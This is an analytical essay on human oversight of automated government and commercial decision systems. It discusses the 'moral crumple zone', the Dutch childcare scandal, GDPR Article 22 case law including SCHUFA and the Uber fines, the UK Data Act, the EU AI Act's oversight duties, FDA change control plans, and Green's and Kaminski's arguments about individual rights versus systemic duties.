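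### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation. After Three Mile Island, newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. The operators had made mistakes, but their instruments were misleading, and the plant's managers had known about clogged filters for weeks.

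In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving in control two relatively junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

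US aviation rules still make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish argues that designers have divided control between people and machines without dividing responsibility in the same way. She doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that automation makes flying more dangerous overall. Operators also don't always become what she calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators spent months tracing the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Her evidence is a small number of famous accidents, so it can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

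An organisation that names a reviewer as its safeguard can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. The reviewer in the earlier quota example has time to check only 39 of her 100 daily cases. If she approves a wrongful refusal among the other 61, the office's records will show that a person approved it. Her manager can then retrain or dismiss her, and the quota will stay in place. Planting errors among the cases could show what reviewers can fairly be held responsible for. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors under normal conditions, whoever set those conditions is responsible.

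In the Dutch scandal, parents took the blame, although they didn't operate the system. Officials wanted to put fraudulent childcare agencies out of business, and did so partly by reclaiming money from the parents who used them. Applying Elish's concept to these parents stretches it, but they were in a similar position to operators because they bore the consequences of failures in a system they didn't control.

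### If the system is responsible, is anyone?

Supporters of individual approval can object that system-level responsibility easily ends up belonging to nobody. A signature at least identifies the person who made a decision. When a whole system fails, each department can say another was responsible, as happened in the Netherlands. Weekers, at Finance, didn't press Social Affairs to change the law because policy belonged to that ministry. In 2014 the minister for Social Affairs, Lodewijk Asscher, referred members of parliament to Finance when they asked for a solution for parents with large debts. The inquiry concluded that nobody had taken responsibility for the whole system.

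One answer is to name an owner for each rule and another owner for the combined result. Both need the power to change what they own. Otherwise they are just more senior moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they could not prevent. Owners who expect punishment for every error may also hide errors. High-reliability organisations try to avoid this by holding people accountable more for how they respond to a problem than for the problem itself.

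The office can also require a rule's owner to investigate. For instance, after three successful appeals on the same ground, the owner might have to search for similar cases and report the number within a month. At the benefits office, where 80 appeals a year succeed because of the faulty rule, the third would come after about two weeks. Such a duty would have made it much harder for Snel and his officials to treat CAF 11 as an isolated case. The Ombudsman reported on it in August 2017, but the government's auditors didn't begin to examine similar cases until September 2019.

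Outside auditors can find failures that managers would rather not look for, provided they inspect the system themselves. In July 2017 the tax office told the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The authority reports that the tax office did not admit until April 2019 that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. The citizenship indicator had remained in the model until at least October 2018. The authority's investigators then visited the tax office, questioned staff and examined its computer systems. The authority fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), long after the damage was done, and the fine was paid with public money.

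The Dutch data protection authority is still trying to get the tax office to check its own software. In August 2025 it asked for a plan to test the tools that select people for checks, according to the Ministerie van Financiën memo *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The digital rights group Bits of Freedom reports in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the authority questions whether many of these algorithms are lawful and that the tax office considers the criticism exaggerated. While the two disagree, people remain subject to any tools the tax office keeps running, so an audit also needs a deadline after which someone must switch off a tool that the tax office can't justify.

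## What the law requires

A deadline for switching off an unjustified tool has little force unless the law requires it. Lawmakers have taken two approaches to automated decisions. Some laws require human involvement in individual decisions, or give the people affected a right to it. Others require whoever builds or runs a system to manage its risks, whether or not anyone disputes a decision.

| Law | What it requires | Position in late 2026 |
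|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits on decisions that software makes alone, usually with a human second look on request | In force, with an amendment under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | More freedom to automate, with a human second look on request | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk software that a person can oversee, override and stop | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
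| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 17 and 72 | Risk management, quality management and monitoring after release | Applies from the same dates |
| US change control plans for medical devices | A regulator's clearance of the method for updating software | In use |

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

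Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation could try to escape it by having an official click "approve" on every decision. The person affected would then lose the guarantee of human review, even though nobody had really considered the decision. European regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

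The EU Court of Justice broadened what counts as an automated decision in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay credit. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA answered that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If the score hadn't counted as a decision, the woman could not have used Article 22 against SCHUFA, and the lender generally wouldn't have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

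The court didn't say how much influence is too much. Courts would learn more from how reviewers respond to planted errors than from how often lenders follow the score, because even a perfect reviewer would usually agree with accurate software.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, partly because the company had not explained their qualifications or knowledge. An organisation that relies on human reviewers therefore has to prove that they contribute to the decisions. But the ruling doesn't clearly require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, which is harder to produce than training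 records.

The Dutch data protection authority later fined Uber for decisions in which it found no human involvement. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings, and blocked accounts automatically. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, while persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent one. The fine, announced in August 2026, was €824,990,000, or almost 2% of Uber's annual turnover according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that the authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about the automated decisions, but says the violations have stopped. Uber has appealed. It considers the fine disproportionate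 and says that people now take part in these decisions.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of three grounds on which organisations may make them. The Czech industry confederation, SP ČR (2026), welcomes this as clearer and more consistent with the AI Act. The grounds match the existing exceptions, but under the Commission's wording the contract ground would apply even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would remove an argument against unnecessary automation.

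The change may not survive. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups, and its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists changes on research, biometric data and breach notices but none to Article 22, which suggests that governments left the article unchanged. The existing text still applies, as talks with the European Parliament will start only once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

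### A looser rule in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant decisions by software alone on the basis of their "legitimate interests", without needing a contract, a specific law or consent. Mills & Reeve stress that organisations must still tell people about these decisions and offer a way to contest them, including human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

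These safeguards apply when a decision has had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* described this power while the Act was still before Parliament. Under a broad definition, fewer people would have a right to review.

HMRC staff opened a Child Benefit enquiry on each name left on the list, and it is debatable whether that was meaningful involvement in suspending the payments. If it wasn't, the parent in Belfast would be entitled to the Act's safeguards. But she could already send in evidence and ask for a second look, and the Act doesn't require an organisation to offer its safeguards before a decision takes effect. The month's notice that HMRC introduced in 2026 would therefore help her more.

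Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger protection. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", the committee wrote, in a passage quoted by Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

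Information and independence may still not be enough. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had both, yet many deferred to the AI. A regulator that adopted the committee's standard would need to test reviewers on cases with known answers, because nobody can tell from a file whether the reviewer's view was her own.

The committee also argues that UK law places too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI and too little on those that develop it. Not every regulator thinks new legislation is necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The government had two months to respond, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry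 of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines human oversight with duties on the whole system. Its strictest general rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include deciding who can have public benefits, scoring borrowers and selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to make effective human oversight possible. It lists five things the overseer should be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Earlier cases show how difficult each can be:

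| What the overseer should be able to do | Difficulty in practice |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Only six of 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI in the heart-sound trial had become less reliable |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one, even after a warning |
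| Interpret the output correctly | Clear explanations made clinicians less accurate when the advice was wrong |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Some managers in Poland's employment service prohibited overrides |
| Interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt | Knight Capital had no procedure for disconnecting its faulty trading software |

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. It also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a developer could supply a clear screen and a working stop button, and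 the organisation using the system could supply trained staff, while reviewers still missed most of the errors.

Article 9 requires developers to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. They must first eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give users information and training. A developer who counts human approval as one of these controls should arguably have to test whether it works. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, but regulators could read Article 9 this way without new legislation.

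Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for testing, handling data and changing the software, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. Under Article 72, the developer must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release. This monitoring could alert the company that maintains the benefits office's software to the faulty rule, provided the office shares its sample results and overturned decisions.

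None of these duties applies yet. The EU adopted the AI part of its Omnibus simplification package on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law. This change moved the high-risk duties for listed uses, such as benefits and credit, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise text contained the same dates and justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. There is therefore no enforcement record to show whether Articles 9, 14, 17 and 72 work.

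The Act covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act, even though it decided who owed the government money. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion, so it may give more protection to a person affected by a fixed rule.

### Clearing a method of change

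The maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker retrains every month. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA review in advance how a maker will change a device. The maker can then release each change under the plan without a new application.

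Under FDA guidance, a plan for changing the software should have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the software, and release the update. It also specifies the results the update must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control those risks. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

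Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures on X-rays. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new images, provided that each version finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set and raises no more false alarms than the version the FDA cleared. The FDA would review this plan once instead of reviewing each of 12 updates a year. It would examine the thresholds before the company relied on them, whereas trading firms choose their own thresholds under the Market Access Rule.

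The arrangement is safe only if the test is good. Suppose an update slightly worse than the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company produces one such update every month, the chance that at least one reaches hospitals within a year is about 46%. The company can reduce this risk by using larger test sets and monitoring the device in use.

A plan can also use the wrong measure. If Robodebt's designers had only needed to show that their method gave the correct income for the year, averaging would have passed. A regulator who knew benefit law would have asked for accuracy in each fortnight.

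Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that a developer specifies at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so making them later does not require another assessment. For an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, reviewing changes in advance takes far less work than reviewing each decision, but it does not help a claimant whose record contains a mistyped date of birth.

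### Green's objections to human oversight laws

Green collected 41 laws, proposed laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found three approaches. Twenty documents restrict decisions made solely by software, and 12 of those give people a right to human intervention afterwards. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion to depart from the software's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining the term precisely.

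His first criticism is that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. Besides the research on automation bias, he cites London police officers who judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. But American judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

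Green acknowledges contrary evidence from a study in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It is hard to establish whether a judge was wrong to detain someone, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Green also wrote before the SCHUFA and Amsterdam rulings, which made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer.

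His second criticism is that human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. Allegheny County defended its screening tool by pointing out that workers were willing to use their own judgement. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges could still decide how much weight to give them. If people use that discretion badly, human oversight protects the algorithm from scrutiny while frontline workers take the blame, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

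Green proposes replacing reliance on human oversight with institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm permissible if it violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the task.

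### Can agencies supply the evidence?

Agencies can collect part of the evidence with less work than they might fear. Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right, so an agency can test its reviewers by re-examining the decisions they change. Suppose the benefits office ran a pilot with 5,000 decisions, and its reviewers had a detection rate of 50% and a false override rate of 3%. They would change 244 decisions, 100 of them correctly. Checking those 244 at ten minutes each would take about 41 hours. The check would show that 41% of the overrides were right, give or take six percentage points, which is enough to conclude that the reviewers were adding more errors than they removed.

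A small agency would find this harder. A city that makes 2,000 welfare decisions a year would need two and a half years to collect 244 overrides at the same rates. It could share results with other cities that use the same software, but those results might not apply to its own reviewers if their workload and training differ.

The larger problem is that the agency needs the evidence before it adopts the software. One solution is a trial in which staff review the software's proposals while the old process still decides the real cases. But reviewers may behave differently when nothing depends on their answers and no backlog is building up. HMRC's pilot also shows how easily an agency can test one process and introduce another. Approval should therefore cover the staffing, the time allowed per case and the order of checks as well as the software, and lapse if the agency changes any of them.

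Strict evidence rules could also block improvements. Suppose the benefits office's staff get 7% of decisions wrong without software, while the software gets 4.88% wrong with reviewers and 4% wrong without them. On a strict reading of Green's test, the office could not adopt the software with reviewers, because the oversight doesn't work. It could not drop the reviewers either, since he rejects leaving governments to depend on algorithms alone. The office would have to keep its old process, with the 7% error rate.

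Public approval has its own risks. Voters may readily approve a harsh system for people they suspect of cheating, as the political outcry before the Dutch childcare scandal suggests. Official approval can also make a bad method look respectable, as Green finds human oversight does, and as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report did for Robodebt. Publishing the evidence would at least have made it much harder for Australian officials to hide that averaging usually gave the wrong debt.

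### Whether rights and systemic duties need each other

In *Binary Governance* (2019), the legal scholar Margot Kaminski argues that individual rights and systemic duties each serve purposes that the other can't. She distinguishes three reasons for regulating algorithmic decisions: to prevent errors and discrimination, to respect people's dignity, and to make decision-makers justify what they do. Systemic duties suit the first aim best, because discrimination is rarely visible in a single case. Individual rights do more to protect dignity and let the affected person demand a justification.

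Kaminski argues that individual rights and systemic duties make each other work better. Regulators often rely on companies to work out the details of systemic duties, since companies know their own software. Without outside scrutiny, companies can end up writing rules that suit themselves. People who can demand explanations and contest decisions provide some of that scrutiny. A company that has to document and test its system will, in turn, have something useful to show a person who asks why she was refused. Kaminski finds both individual rights and systemic duties in the GDPR but thinks the public sees too little of how the systemic duties are carried out.

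The Uber fine supports her argument. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the case began in 2020 with a collective complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority then penalised the whole practice, with a fine equal to about €4.8 million per complaining driver. Uber could not have escaped the fine by restoring those drivers' accounts. The Australian government tried a similar approach when Robodebt recipients went to court. But the fine came six years after the complaint and about four years after the period it covers, too late to help a driver who needed to pay the rent.

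Some systemic duties don't depend on complaints because the regulator has its own source of information. American states face financial charges for their food assistance programmes based on a random sample of cases, and the FDA can keep a device off the market until its maker provides evidence. The AI Act gives regulators less information, because most developers of high-risk systems for uses such as benefits and credit will assess their own compliance. Authorities can inspect them, but will have to choose which ones.

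The AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the authority. For many high-risk decisions, it also gives the person affected a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the system. These rights help only people who know that software played a part, and Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports the UK committee's warning that many may not know. Even a well-informed applicant can't see that similar people from another group got a different answer. Complaints alone will miss that kind of discrimination, so the authority also needs to inspect systems and draw its own random samples of decisions.
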